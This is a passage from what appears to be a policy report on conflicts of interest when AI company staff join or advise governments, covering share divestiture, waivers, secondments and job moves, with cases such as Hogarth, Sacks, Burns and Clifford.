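Selling the shares ends the conflict in law, but it can be expensive. If the hypothetical engineer's 20,000 shares had cost her almost nothing, she would owe about $570,000 at the top federal capital gains rate of 23.8%, which includes the surcharge on investment income. A certificate of divestiture removes most of this deterrent. The federal guide *Resolving Conflicts of Interest* explains that an official can postpone the tax if the Office of Government Ethics issues the certificate before the sale and the official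 reinvests the money in permitted property. Permitted property means Treasury securities or diversified funds. Congress left special government employees out of the scheme, so the part-time advisers who are most likely to come from industry have to pay the tax at once.

Someone who leaves for government two years into a four-year equity grant would lose the unvested half, and the employer might offer to vest those shares early. Early vesting after the person has taken office may be an illegal supplement to a federal salary. If it is worth more than $10,000, it may bar the official for two years from matters in which the old employer is a party, even if the payment came before the new job began. The main exception is for a company that already does the same for people who leave for other jobs. The rule makes sense because gratitude for such a large gift could bias an official more than the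 shares themselves would have. But it also means that the people who join the government with the fewest conflicts are often those who gave up the most money.

A waiver lifts the ban while letting the person keep the interest. The official responsible for the appointment must find that the interest is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the integrity of the person's work. Agencies generally consider a waiver only when no exemption applies and neither recusal nor a sale is reasonable. Among other factors, they may consider the size of the holding relative to the person's other assets. This is reasonable because losing $50,000 matters less to a rich person, but it also makes waivers easier to justify for the wealthiest people. The engineer's $2.41 million holding, which may be nearly everything she has, would be about 0.24% of a $1 billion fortune.

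### What a stock-market listing changes

The listing allows former Anthropic staff to use the small-holding exemptions, but only for actual shares. Options and RSUs don't qualify, even in a listed company, because their holders do not yet own the stock. Few early employees will have holdings small enough to qualify. The listing will also make shares easier to sell, although companies usually bar staff from selling for up to six months afterwards. Once that period ends, an official can no longer justify keeping the shares by saying there is no buyer.

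The listing also means that civil servants with no other connection to Anthropic will come to own a very small stake in it through their ordinary savings, as index funds buy its shares. The exemption for diversified funds covers these holdings. Without it, almost everyone with a pension would be disqualified.

A stock market listing also creates a new temptation. A government tester who finds a dangerous flaw in an unreleased model knows something that could move the company's share price, and can trade on it within minutes, although insider-trading law covers officials too. While the company was private, the tester would have had trouble finding anyone to trade with.

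### Ian Hogarth at AISI

In June 2023, Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor and early backer of Anthropic, became chair of the task force that grew into AISI. British officials dealt with his holdings through an individual agreement with the ministry's most senior civil servant. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, sets out the terms.

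Officials found that four of his investments fell directly within the task force's scope: Anthropic, the AI safety start-up Conjecture, the AI security company Lakera, and Stability AI, which makes image generators. He sold the first three, as well as his stake in Faculty, a British AI firm, although it was out of scope. He arranged to gain nothing personally from his Stability AI shares.

The most unusual term set the sale price at what the shares were worth when Hogarth became chair, rather than when he sold them. Any rise in between, including one that his own decisions might have caused, went to someone else. If he had only been required to sell, he would have had an interest in the share price until the sale and a reason to delay it.

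The decision cost Hogarth a lot of money. The New York Times put Anthropic's value at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and reported in May 2026 that it could soon reach $900 billion. A $100,000 stake at the first valuation would be worth over $22 million at the second, before allowing for shares issued since. Hogarth told the newspaper that the choice was expensive but right, and said, "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all."

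Under the agreement, Hogarth stayed a general partner at Plural, a venture capital firm, but promised to keep out of its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within AISI's scope. He also had to give up any direct economic interest in such companies, though he could keep interests he held as a minority passive investor in a collective fund. American law makes a similar exception, but only for diversified funds or for small sums in specialised ones, whereas a venture fund may own a few dozen companies in a single industry. Hogarth also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies he had invested in, and not to share what he learned as chair with his outside interests. Outsiders can't check either promise, and the declaration does not give the value of what he sold or kept.

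### David Sacks at the White House

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency as a special government employee while continuing to work for his firm, Craft Ventures. He and Craft sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it his own, according to an ethics memo (Weiss, 2025). According to another memo, reported in June 2025, he was selling his holdings in AI developers and large cloud companies, such as xAI and Meta (Axios, 2025).

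Sacks and Craft still had more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to public documents cited in an NPR story published by Michigan Public, *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Two White House waivers allowed him to work on policy that affected his remaining investments. The first, of 5 March 2025, covered "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", as quoted in The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*, and the second covered AI. White House officials wrote that his remaining investments were "not so substantial" as to influence his service, according to a New York Times investigation, *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025).

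Kathleen Clark, who teaches government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis, and compared them to an advance presidential pardon. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee objected that Sacks's financial disclosure form was not public, so outsiders could not verify the facts on which the crypto waiver relied. In September 2025, Senator Warren's office (2025) asked in a letter whether he had exceeded the 130 days a year that a special government employee may serve. The letter said that only that status allowed him to keep drawing pay from Craft.

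Sacks responded on his podcast that he had sold promising investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars. "It's actually cost me a lot of money to serve," he said. He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and found no conflict among his firm's investments. President Trump had dismissed the head of that office a month before the first waiver. A White House spokeswoman said that Sacks had addressed potential conflicts and called his insights invaluable.

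The public filings are not enough to determine whether he ended up better off financially, because they omit the value of the stakes he kept and the dates he sold the others.

The policies Sacks supported also cannot show whether his investments influenced him. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, which Sacks had championed, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered onerous. OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for it for months. The order may well have been good for Sacks's investments, but a venture capitalist who sincerely believed that state laws hold back start-ups would have wanted it even if he had no investments. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and an opponent of the order, told NPR that he objected to Sacks's judgment, not his conflicts of interest.

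Sacks's case differs from Hogarth's partly because Sacks had a broader job. AISI had a narrow remit, and only four of Hogarth's investments fell directly within it. Sacks advised on all of AI and crypto, so almost any technology investor in his post would have had hundreds of conflicting stakes, many of them unlisted and slow to sell. The White House could have given him a narrower job to get an investor's advice without the conflicts. It could also have used the British idea of fixing the price of his stakes on the day of appointment, so that he gained nothing from later rises in the value of unsold stakes. Sacks has since left the post for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*.

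### Shares as a condition of silence

Shares can create a conflict of interest because their price can change, but a company's power to take them away can also influence what an expert says. This second risk came to light in May 2024.

Kelsey Piper reported in Vox (*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, 2024) that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all of their vested equity. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, left without signing. In June 2024, Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times that Kokotajlo's equity was worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his wealth.

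Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded within a day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel equity or to keep former employees out of tender offers. Excluding people from tender offers was nearly as strong a power as cancelling their equity, because unlisted shares are of little use to people who can't sell them. Later that month OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, and released them from the promise not to criticise unless the promise was mutual.

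In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that some of the company's past severance agreements, like OpenAI's, had included non-disparagement terms. McCandlish said that people who had signed them were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns.

For a government that takes advice from former employees, agreements like these are worse than an ordinary shareholding. A ministry can allow for shares it knows an adviser owns, but an adviser who has secretly agreed to stay silent may answer every question truthfully and still leave out what the ministry most needs to know. The agreement would not appear on a form that lists shareholdings. Whistleblower law may protect some disclosures, but a person with $1.7 million at risk may not want to test which ones.

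Since May 2024, OpenAI's stated position has been that former employees keep their vested equity whatever they say about the company. Mutual non-disparagement agreements and ordinary duties to protect trade secrets remained in force. An unlisted company can still decide when former employees sell their shares. It loses most of that control if it goes public, because once the initial ban on sales ends, they can sell to anyone and then speak about the company.

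## Secondments into government

A government can borrow experts on secondment for a few months or years instead of hiring them. An engineer who leaves an AI company for a ministry can end most of her conflict of interest by selling her shares, but a secondee's conflict lasts as long as the placement because she still works for the company.

### Pay, supervision and the job to go back to

The host department usually directs a secondee's work while the employer keeps paying the salary. UKRI (2026), a model agreement for policy fellowships from Britain's main public research funder, has the fellow report to a line manager in the host department but stay off its payroll. UKRI pays a grant to the fellow's employer. No10 Innovation Fellows, a British government scheme for technologists, also accepts secondees. Their employers keep paying their normal salary and benefits, and the government reimburses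 up to £85,000.

Under that cap, if an AI company pays an engineer £300,000 a year and gets £85,000 back, it is giving the government £215,000 worth of her time. The company may want nothing in return except a more experienced employee, but she knows that it pays most of her salary.

The job waiting for a secondee probably influences her more than the pay does. A secondee from OpenAI would know which managers will decide her next promotion, and they may know which rules she worked on. An ordinary recruit may also hope to return to industry, but has no particular employer to please. In one respect this makes a secondee's conflict easier to handle, because an ethics officer knows which company to keep her away from without guessing her plans.

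Sometimes one organisation pays for a secondment and another holds the secondee's job open. In January 2026 the UK government announced that $1 million from Meta would support a group of AI fellows, who would spend a year building open-source tools for public services. The fellows it named came from universities and the Alan Turing Institute, which runs the programme, so they have no job at Meta to return to, but they might still hope that Meta will fund a second year.

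A secondee's access to sensitive information depends on the team they join. Someone who modernises a benefits office's software learns little about rival AI companies, but a secondee at AISI could see those companies' unreleased models.

### Loans from universities and nonprofits

In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, some nonprofits, and state, local and tribal governments. The Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, explains the terms in *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. A loan can last two years and be extended for up to two more. The agreement should guarantee that the employee can return to their old job or a comparable one. The agency and the lending organization negotiate who pays the salary, so the agency may pay all of it or none.

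Some people on loan receive a temporary federal appointment, while others stay employees of their home institution for most purposes. Federal conflict-of-interest law covers both groups, and section 208 bars them from working on matters in which their home institution has a financial interest. They may lead projects but may not rate or discipline federal staff. The Office of Personnel Management's terms don't prohibit policy work.

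The home institution keeps some power over the placement. Either side can end a loan at any time, and the agency must end it at once if the person no longer works for the institution. A think tank that dismissed an analyst on loan would therefore also remove her from her government post.

Ordinary companies can't lend staff under the Act. The Code of Federal Regulations generally requires organisations other than governments and universities to document their nonprofit status. The Act restricts which employers can lend staff, but does much less to restrict where those staff used to work. An engineer who left OpenAI for an eligible think tank could be lent to an agency after 90 days in the new job, possibly while still owning OpenAI shares. Section 208 would apply to those shares as it does for any other official.

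Stanford University lent Rob Reich, a political philosopher, to the US AI Safety Institute during his sabbatical. He joined in April 2024 as roughly its fifth employee and left on 17 January 2025 to spend the rest of the sabbatical on his own projects. Congress had never funded the institute. It ran on "couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget, Reich (2025) recalled in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*. He thought one of his chief qualifications was that he cost the government nothing, and he called it "bizarre" that American law lets outside bodies pay for full-time federal employees.

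Stanford doesn't sell frontier models, so Reich's right to return there gave him little obvious reason to favour any developer. Another drawback of free staff is that an office without money has to take people whose employers can spare them. Reich, who worked on governance, said he was not deeply skilled in the technical side of AI safety. The institute also found technical staff, hiring Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, on the same day as Reich.

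### The Matheny and Buchanan documents

A secondment to the Biden White House has drawn much more criticism. Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022. Documents released under the Freedom of Information Act show that Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Benjamin Buchanan, who led a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity, to help write AI policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes the arrangement, in which Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits and the federal government reimbursed it each month.

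The critics are concerned about who funded Georgetown's CSET. Nearly all of its money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. Buchanan later helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such controls.

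Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had already complained about such secondments in letters to federal agencies in 2024. He argued that AI fellows might be shaping policy for their organisations' funders, and that large AI companies were influencing the administration "from the inside" to hold back competitors.

Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He said the Act was meant for recruiting academics with technical knowledge, and that President Trump had also used it to hire AI experts.

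The documents weaken one version of the criticism because they show that the government reimbursed Georgetown, so taxpayers paid for Buchanan's work in the White House. The remaining criticism is that he had a post to return to at a university whose AI policy centre depended on one donor, who owned part of an AI company. Section 208 hardly covers that kind of tie, since it applies when a decision affects the home institution's finances, and chip exports have little effect on Georgetown's. Buchanan could therefore have fully complied with the law without resolving Cruz's objection.

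But connections alone do not prove the objection. Anthropic was a new company when Buchanan entered the White House, and its letter came about four years later, so the letter shows only that the company came to like the policy. As the Washington Examiner itself pointed out, donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan said he had worked throughout his career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI, which would explain his support for the controls without any donor influence.

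### US Tech Force

The Trump administration has given companies a way to place staff in government through US Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025 to recruit technologists for fixed terms in federal agencies. The government needed them partly because about 322,000 federal employees, including technologists, had left between January and November of that year. About 30 companies, including Microsoft, Uber and the defence firm Anduril, agreed to provide managers for the programme, according to Nextgov's *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026).

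Managers who join the US Tech Force from companies become full-time government employees but take leave from their old employers instead of resigning. They can keep their shares and are meant to be able to return to their old jobs afterwards, according to Nextgov's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025).

The plan raised a legal problem under section 209 of Title 18, which bans outside pay for government work and can bring prison or a fine for both the official and the company. Restricted stock units that vest during the placement might have counted as such pay, but in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that they generally don't. In the typical case it considered, a company awards shares in December 2024, to vest quarterly over three years, and the employee starts a year in government in January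 2026. Because the company fixed the amounts and dates before anyone discussed the placement, the office treated the shares as a reward for earlier work.

If the award were worth $600,000, $50,000 would vest each quarter. At a constant share price, the employee would receive $200,000 during the year in government and another $200,000 in the year after it, provided she still worked for the company. If she had resigned to join the government, she would normally have lost all $400,000. She therefore has a financial reason to stay with the company even if it promises her nothing else.

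The Office of Legal Counsel accepted that companies award such shares partly to keep staff for the long term. That purpose may be legitimate, but it is also why the shares could divide a secondee's loyalties. The opinion relied on other safeguards against that risk. OPM had asked the office to assume that members would stay out of any matter affecting their company, and had said that they would work on "discrete technology projects" and not in policymaking posts. The office also advised that companies should nominate people only after making any discretionary share awards, so that an award couldn't serve as a reward for going on secondment.

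The hypothetical employer in the opinion is large, publicly traded and diversified, which describes Microsoft better than Anthropic or OpenAI. The office declined to cover start-ups or the more unusual pay of top executives, and said that a company's actual terms could change its conclusion.

Scott Kupor, OPM's director, told reporters at the launch that officials had "run down all the various conflict issues". By April 2026 he would not rule out the risk of conflicts, according to *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce* (Rogelberg, 2026). *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (Nextgov, 2026) reported that OPM also plans to use the legal opinion for further programmes. The opinion's reasoning about shares isn't limited to Tech Force, so the restriction to technical projects could matter more as these programmes grow.

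### Detachment 201

In June 2025, the US Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201, to serve part-time as senior advisers. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025), they were Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data company Palantir; and Bob McGrew, an adviser to the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. McGrew had earlier led research at OpenAI.

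Reserve service is a looser arrangement than a secondment because a reservist can do the company job and the government job in the same week. The four executives would not recuse themselves from business dealings with the Defense Department, according to Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025). A Tech Force engineer has far less influence than a chief technology officer but is supposed to avoid every government matter that affects her employer.

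The Army swore in three more executives in June 2026, one of them from the internet company Cloudflare. The Next Web reported concern that members might have conflicts of interest because their companies held billions of dollars in defence contracts. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* credits the first group with useful strategic advice and describes Weil as a former OpenAI executive.

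The Army buys AI and doesn't regulate it, so the main danger is that an adviser steers it towards products like those his company sells. The unit matters for regulation mostly as a precedent, because it shows that the US government will take advice from serving executives of frontier AI companies without requiring them to leave their companies.

### Placements in Britain's technology department

Britain's best-documented cases come from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which oversaw AI policy before the government merged it with the business department in July 2026 (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026). Ethan Shone of the news site openDemocracy found that three outside organisations had placed staff there (*Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*, 2026). The three, none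 of which is a frontier AI company, were the Tony Blair Institute (TBI), a think tank and consultancy; the Ellison Institute of Technology, an Oxford research institute founded by Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle; and Faculty, the British AI firm whose shares Ian Hogarth sold when he joined the government.

The most unusual case is Laura Gilbert's. She had founded the government's in-house AI team, and openDemocracy reported that the TBI hired her and lent her straight back to her old job. Former officials face limits on lobbying their old colleagues, but someone who returns on secondment has no need to lobby from outside. openDemocracy called the arrangement a potential loophole in those rules.

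Gilbert gave a different account, saying she went back briefly, on secondment from the Ellison Institute, to help move her team into DSIT and hand over to an interim replacement. The TBI also said she had agreed to oversee the transfer. OpenUK's biography, *Dr Laura Gilbert*, lists the Ellison Institute as her employer, with one day a week at the TBI and one at DSIT. If a replacement was already in place, "her old job" probably overstates what she went back to. After four months she left DSIT to become the TBI's head of AI.

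A handover is one of the better reasons for a secondment, since the person who built a team knows things no outsider does. But Gilbert was also advising on the future of a government AI team while working for organisations with an interest in government AI policy. A short contract with the department would have served the same purpose with less conflict of interest.

The TBI also paid for Tom Westgarth, a senior policy adviser, to work in DSIT for 11 months from November 2024. According to Shone, Westgarth wrote on LinkedIn that he had played a key role in drafting the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's main plan for AI. The passages openDemocracy quoted from his profile mention only advice "on delivering" the plan and a "strategic steer" on its priorities. Even so, an outside organisation was paying someone who advised on national AI policy. The TBI replied that the secondment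 was public knowledge because Westgarth had announced it at the time.

Faculty lent DSIT a mid-level employee for four months from October 2024. Earlier that year, it had lent someone for one day a week over two months to Peter Kyle, who became the department's minister after the election. Labour valued that help at £36,000, or about £600 an hour by openDemocracy's estimate, a rate that looks more like a consultancy's fee than a salary. Faculty later won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5 million. They came from the education and housing ministries, so they are poor evidence that a placement in DSIT helped Faculty win business. The government would not say what the secondee had worked on, and Faculty did not comment.

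Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, told openDemocracy that such appointments help large technology companies entrench themselves in government. A government spokesperson replied that they "make no apologies for bringing cutting-edge expertise" into government and that the usual ethics rules apply to all secondees.

### What the official British schemes promise

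DSIT also ran an open scheme, whose terms are easier to judge than those of private arrangements. The scheme offered 12-month, part-time fellowships from autumn 2026 to experts linked to one of nine partner bodies. Most of these were learned or professional societies, but one was techUK, a trade association for technology companies. Fellows stay on their employer's payroll, and the department reimburses the employer for their time at civil service rates. DSIT (2026) listed placements advising on frontier AI and on copyright in AI training, where AI developers and artists have opposing interests.

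According to the brochure, employers will get back someone who understands how policy is made and "how to feed into policy work effectively". techUK's *DSIT opportunities* (2025) advertised "rare access to government decision-making" to members. These are ordinary benefits of experience, but a company would also want them from a lobbyist.

Government Digital and Data's *Digital Secondments Programme Brochure* (2026) requires a written agreement and checks before a placement begins. The Foreign Office's *SRF Guidance handling COI fellows* (2026), which covers visiting academics, makes fellows responsible for knowing the rules that apply during and after their stay. Fellows who are unsure ask their line manager, who can refer the question to a deputy director and the chief scientific adviser. This works when a fellow recognises a conflict, but even a sincere fellow may not notice one.

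### Speed and cost against loyalty and secrets

Secondments can bring in current knowledge quickly. Tech Force stopped taking applications on 2 February 2026, and one report gave March as its target for start dates, according to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. Tech Force used a hiring route that avoids the usual competition. A government that borrows a different engineer every year also avoids relying on someone who last trained a model three years ago. The employer may cover much of the cost.

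These advantages matter most when the sending organisation has little at stake in the work, as with an academic who studies AI and jobs. They matter less when the secondee helps write a rule that her employer will have to follow. Her government colleagues can discount what she says about the rule, but they may not notice how she has influenced which options they consider.

In a testing office, protecting rivals' secrets is the harder problem. Suppose OpenAI lent an engineer to AISI for a year. Recusal, the standard remedy for divided loyalty, would keep her away from OpenAI's models but give her more access to competitors' secrets, because she would test Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's models instead. She would learn when those companies planned to release a model and which attacks got past its safeguards. A confidentiality agreement could stop her from passing on documents, but back at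 OpenAI she would still remember which of a rival's methods had worked.

The rivals might then refuse to submit their models, since testing is voluntary. AISI could avoid this by having her build testing software or teach its staff, without giving her access to anyone's unreleased models. It would still gain some of the knowledge of model training it lacks.

Research for this report found no documented secondment from a frontier AI company directly to AISI or its American counterpart. The nearest cases, including Reich's, came from universities. Asiya Khan of the University of Plymouth, for example, joined a DSIT team studying AI risks and later moved part-time to AISI. Other ministries have brought in many more people from the industries they deal with. In 2022 openDemocracy counted more than 50 employees of arms companies working inside Britain's Ministry of Defence. Nine of them were on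 long-term secondment from BAE Systems, which had sold the ministry more than £4.1 billion of goods and services in a year.

The lack of a known case at the testing offices is only weak evidence that none exists, because central records are poor. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that OPM did not know how often agencies used staff loans under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. In Britain, the minister Feryal Clark told Parliament in a written answer, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), that DSIT's individual units arranged secondments and held the data. When a member of Parliament asked about the consulting firm Hakluyt by name, Clark could still say that the department had taken nobody on secondment from it since July 2024. Clark had given the same answer two weeks earlier to a question that named Palantir.

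## Job moves between AI companies and government

Most experts who move between AI companies and government resign from one before joining the other. Unlike secondees, they have no job to return to, but they can still have a conflict of interest, and its source depends on the direction of the move. Someone who joins a government from a company may feel loyal to her old colleagues and still see the field as they do. An ethics officer can find the old employer on her CV, and the loyalty probably fades with time. Someone who hopes to leave government for a company has a reason to please potential employers. That reason gets stronger as she prepares to leave, and she may be the only person who knows about it.

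### Collin Burns at CAISI

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run its AI testing centre, CAISI. He had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. He started work on a Monday and was no longer in the job by Thursday.

The Washington Post reported that the White House had pushed out a new AI official after four days. The Post's anonymous sources said officials were worried about his time at Anthropic, according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). One source said that nobody had told some senior White House figures beforehand that he had been chosen. Anthropic was then in a legal fight with the administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic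 surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Pentagon head Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk".

The Commerce Department gave a different account. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in another direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). In this account, Burns was still onboarding when the department picked Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in President Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). Both accounts can be true, since a new director's first week is mostly onboarding, but the department's account gives no reason for the change.

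Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, wrote that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job, only to be "rewarded by his country with a punch in the face". Ball did not say how much stock Burns gave up, or whether he sold it or forfeited it. On a typical four-year vesting schedule, someone who resigned after 16 months would have earned a third of the original grant and lost the rest. Ethics law could also have required them to sell the shares they had earned.

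The White House may have objected to a conflict of interest or to Anthropic itself. Burns did have a conflict, because he would have overseen tests of models that his recent colleagues had built, and giving up the stock would not have ended those friendships. Under federal ethics rules, for a year after leaving an employer, an official should normally stay out of matters in which that employer is a party, unless the agency gives permission. This would have been awkward at CAISI, because Anthropic is one of the few developers whose models the centre exists to test. An ethics officer could reasonably have advised against the appointment for that reason alone.

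However, the reported events don't look much like an ethics officer's objection. Anyone vetting Burns would have seen Anthropic on his CV weeks earlier and could have proposed recusal or a delay. The same administration had accepted larger conflicts, such as those of David Sacks at the White House and of the OpenAI and Meta executives in the Army's Detachment 201. Burns differed mainly in which company he came from. Varnham O'Regan reports in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that Anthropic had already annoyed Trump's AI officials by hiring several former Biden staffers.

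A government of either party might not want a recent employee of a company it is in court against to run the office that tests that company's models. But that reason for removing Burns would have applied just as well before he moved house, so he most likely lost the job over a political quarrel. He probably also had a real conflict of interest, which nobody had yet tried to manage.

Burns's removal could affect how later officials behave. If a director's job depends on what the White House thinks of her former employer, a director from an unpopular company has a reason to treat that company harshly to show her independence. Ethics forms don't cover this interest. Burns's removal after four days may also deter researchers who would have to give up a few million dollars in stock to join the government.

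### Matt Clifford at ARIA

Matt Clifford was one of the main designers of British AI policy. He helped set up the task force that became AISI. He also wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan as an adviser to Prime Minister Keir Starmer, a post he gave up in 2025. Since July 2022 he had also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk research, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*.

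On 2 September 2026, Clifford announced that he was joining Anthropic as managing director for international affairs, to lead its work with governments outside North America. Anthropic told The Stack that he would be part of a 70-person policy and global affairs team. He planned to continue chairing ARIA.

The government had already agreed to this. Officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July, according to a letter to Parliament from the science minister, Chris McDonald (2026). They assessed the conflict under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies, and in August the department's interim permanent secretary, its top civil servant, agreed safeguards. Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and other protections were meant to stop the company gaining from what he knew as chair. ARIA had a commercial licence with Anthropic, which made it a customer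 of its chair's new employer. Anthropic said that Clifford had no part in those dealings and couldn't see them, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*.

Two days after the announcement, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the plan "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment officials had made, how they would protect commercially valuable information, and whether the government would ever judge a conflict too serious for recusal to resolve.

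Clifford resigned from ARIA on 7 September, saying he did not want his new job to become "a distraction" from the agency's work (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Nobody has alleged that he did anything improper.

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, asked Clifford to stay on as chair until 6 November while the government looked for a successor, and Clifford agreed. He would hold both jobs for two more months, and the department tightened the terms. ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic during that time, and it had to report to the department every fortnight on how the safeguards were being used. Clifford was also to consider for himself whether Anthropic's public positions clashed with his duties as chair.

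McDonald's reply of 18 September gives the dates and the safeguards but not the assessment behind them. It does not directly answer Onwurah's hardest question, about conflicts too serious for recusal. McDonald expressed confidence in the safeguards and said he had asked officials to look at strengthening how the new department handles conflicts. In a separate letter, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Business and Trade Committee chair Liam Byrne asked whether ministers would review the rules on moves from senior policy jobs to large technology companies. McDonald's promised review does not extend to those rules.

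Clifford could recuse himself from a vote on an Anthropic contract, but his two jobs also overlapped outside such votes. Anthropic was paying him to build good relations with governments, including the one whose ministers oversee ARIA. A minister who met him to discuss ARIA's budget would also have been meeting an Anthropic executive, even if neither of them mentioned the company.

The safeguards also started late. An official's interest in a future employer begins when she starts to hope for the job, or at the latest when talks begin. McDonald's letter gives only the date when officials found out. This doesn't suggest that Clifford favoured Anthropic before then. He published the action plan in January 2025, about 20 months before he took the job, and its promises of computing power and public-sector AI suited the whole industry.

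Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy raised a different concern, telling the Guardian that an official who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can weaken the government's position if it later wants to argue for caution. Clifford would know which arguments had persuaded ministers and which compromises they would accept. Recusal at ARIA could not address this concern, because it is about his work for Anthropic after he left.

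### Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Paul Christiano

At Anthropic, Clifford reports to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. The San Francisco Daily Journal reported Cuéllar's appointment as head of global affairs in *Former Justice Cuéllar joins Anthropic as global affairs chief* (2026). After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he asked a group of experts for advice on frontier AI policy. Cuéllar led the group with Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended more disclosure by developers, outside checks on their safety claims, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a law along similar lines that Anthropic had endorsed.

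Cuéllar joined Anthropic about 14 months after the report came out. There is no public evidence that he expected an offer when he worked on it, and many people with no prospect of a job at Anthropic wanted the same things. The report's recommendations applied to every large developer and went beyond what the law then required. They could still be read as a favour to a future employer, since a law that requires what Anthropic says it already does is easier for Anthropic to follow than for a less open rival.

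The more plausible effect is that such hiring could, over the years, skew the advice governments get, and this doesn't depend on anything Cuéllar did. A company that wants someone to represent it to governments will look for a respected person who already agrees with it, and other experts can see which views led to a senior post. The advice could be skewed even if every adviser is sincere, much as the former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues described for academics.

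Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and joined the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. He gave up a place on Anthropic's oversight body when he joined the institute, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026). In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board while he was still a senior technical adviser at the government's testing centre. The foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it. Christiano also joined the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI.

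According to the foundation, he will stay out of all government matters related to OpenAI and out of all model evaluations. The second promise is unusually broad. It keeps him from testing the models of OpenAI's competitors, which recusal from OpenAI matters alone would have allowed. But evaluating models was his work at the centre, so the government keeps an expert on testing who can't take part in tests. He also still knows how the centre examined other companies' models. The main argument for allowing such appointments is that having him on the board may well improve OpenAI's safety, which would also benefit the public.

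### How many officials have moved

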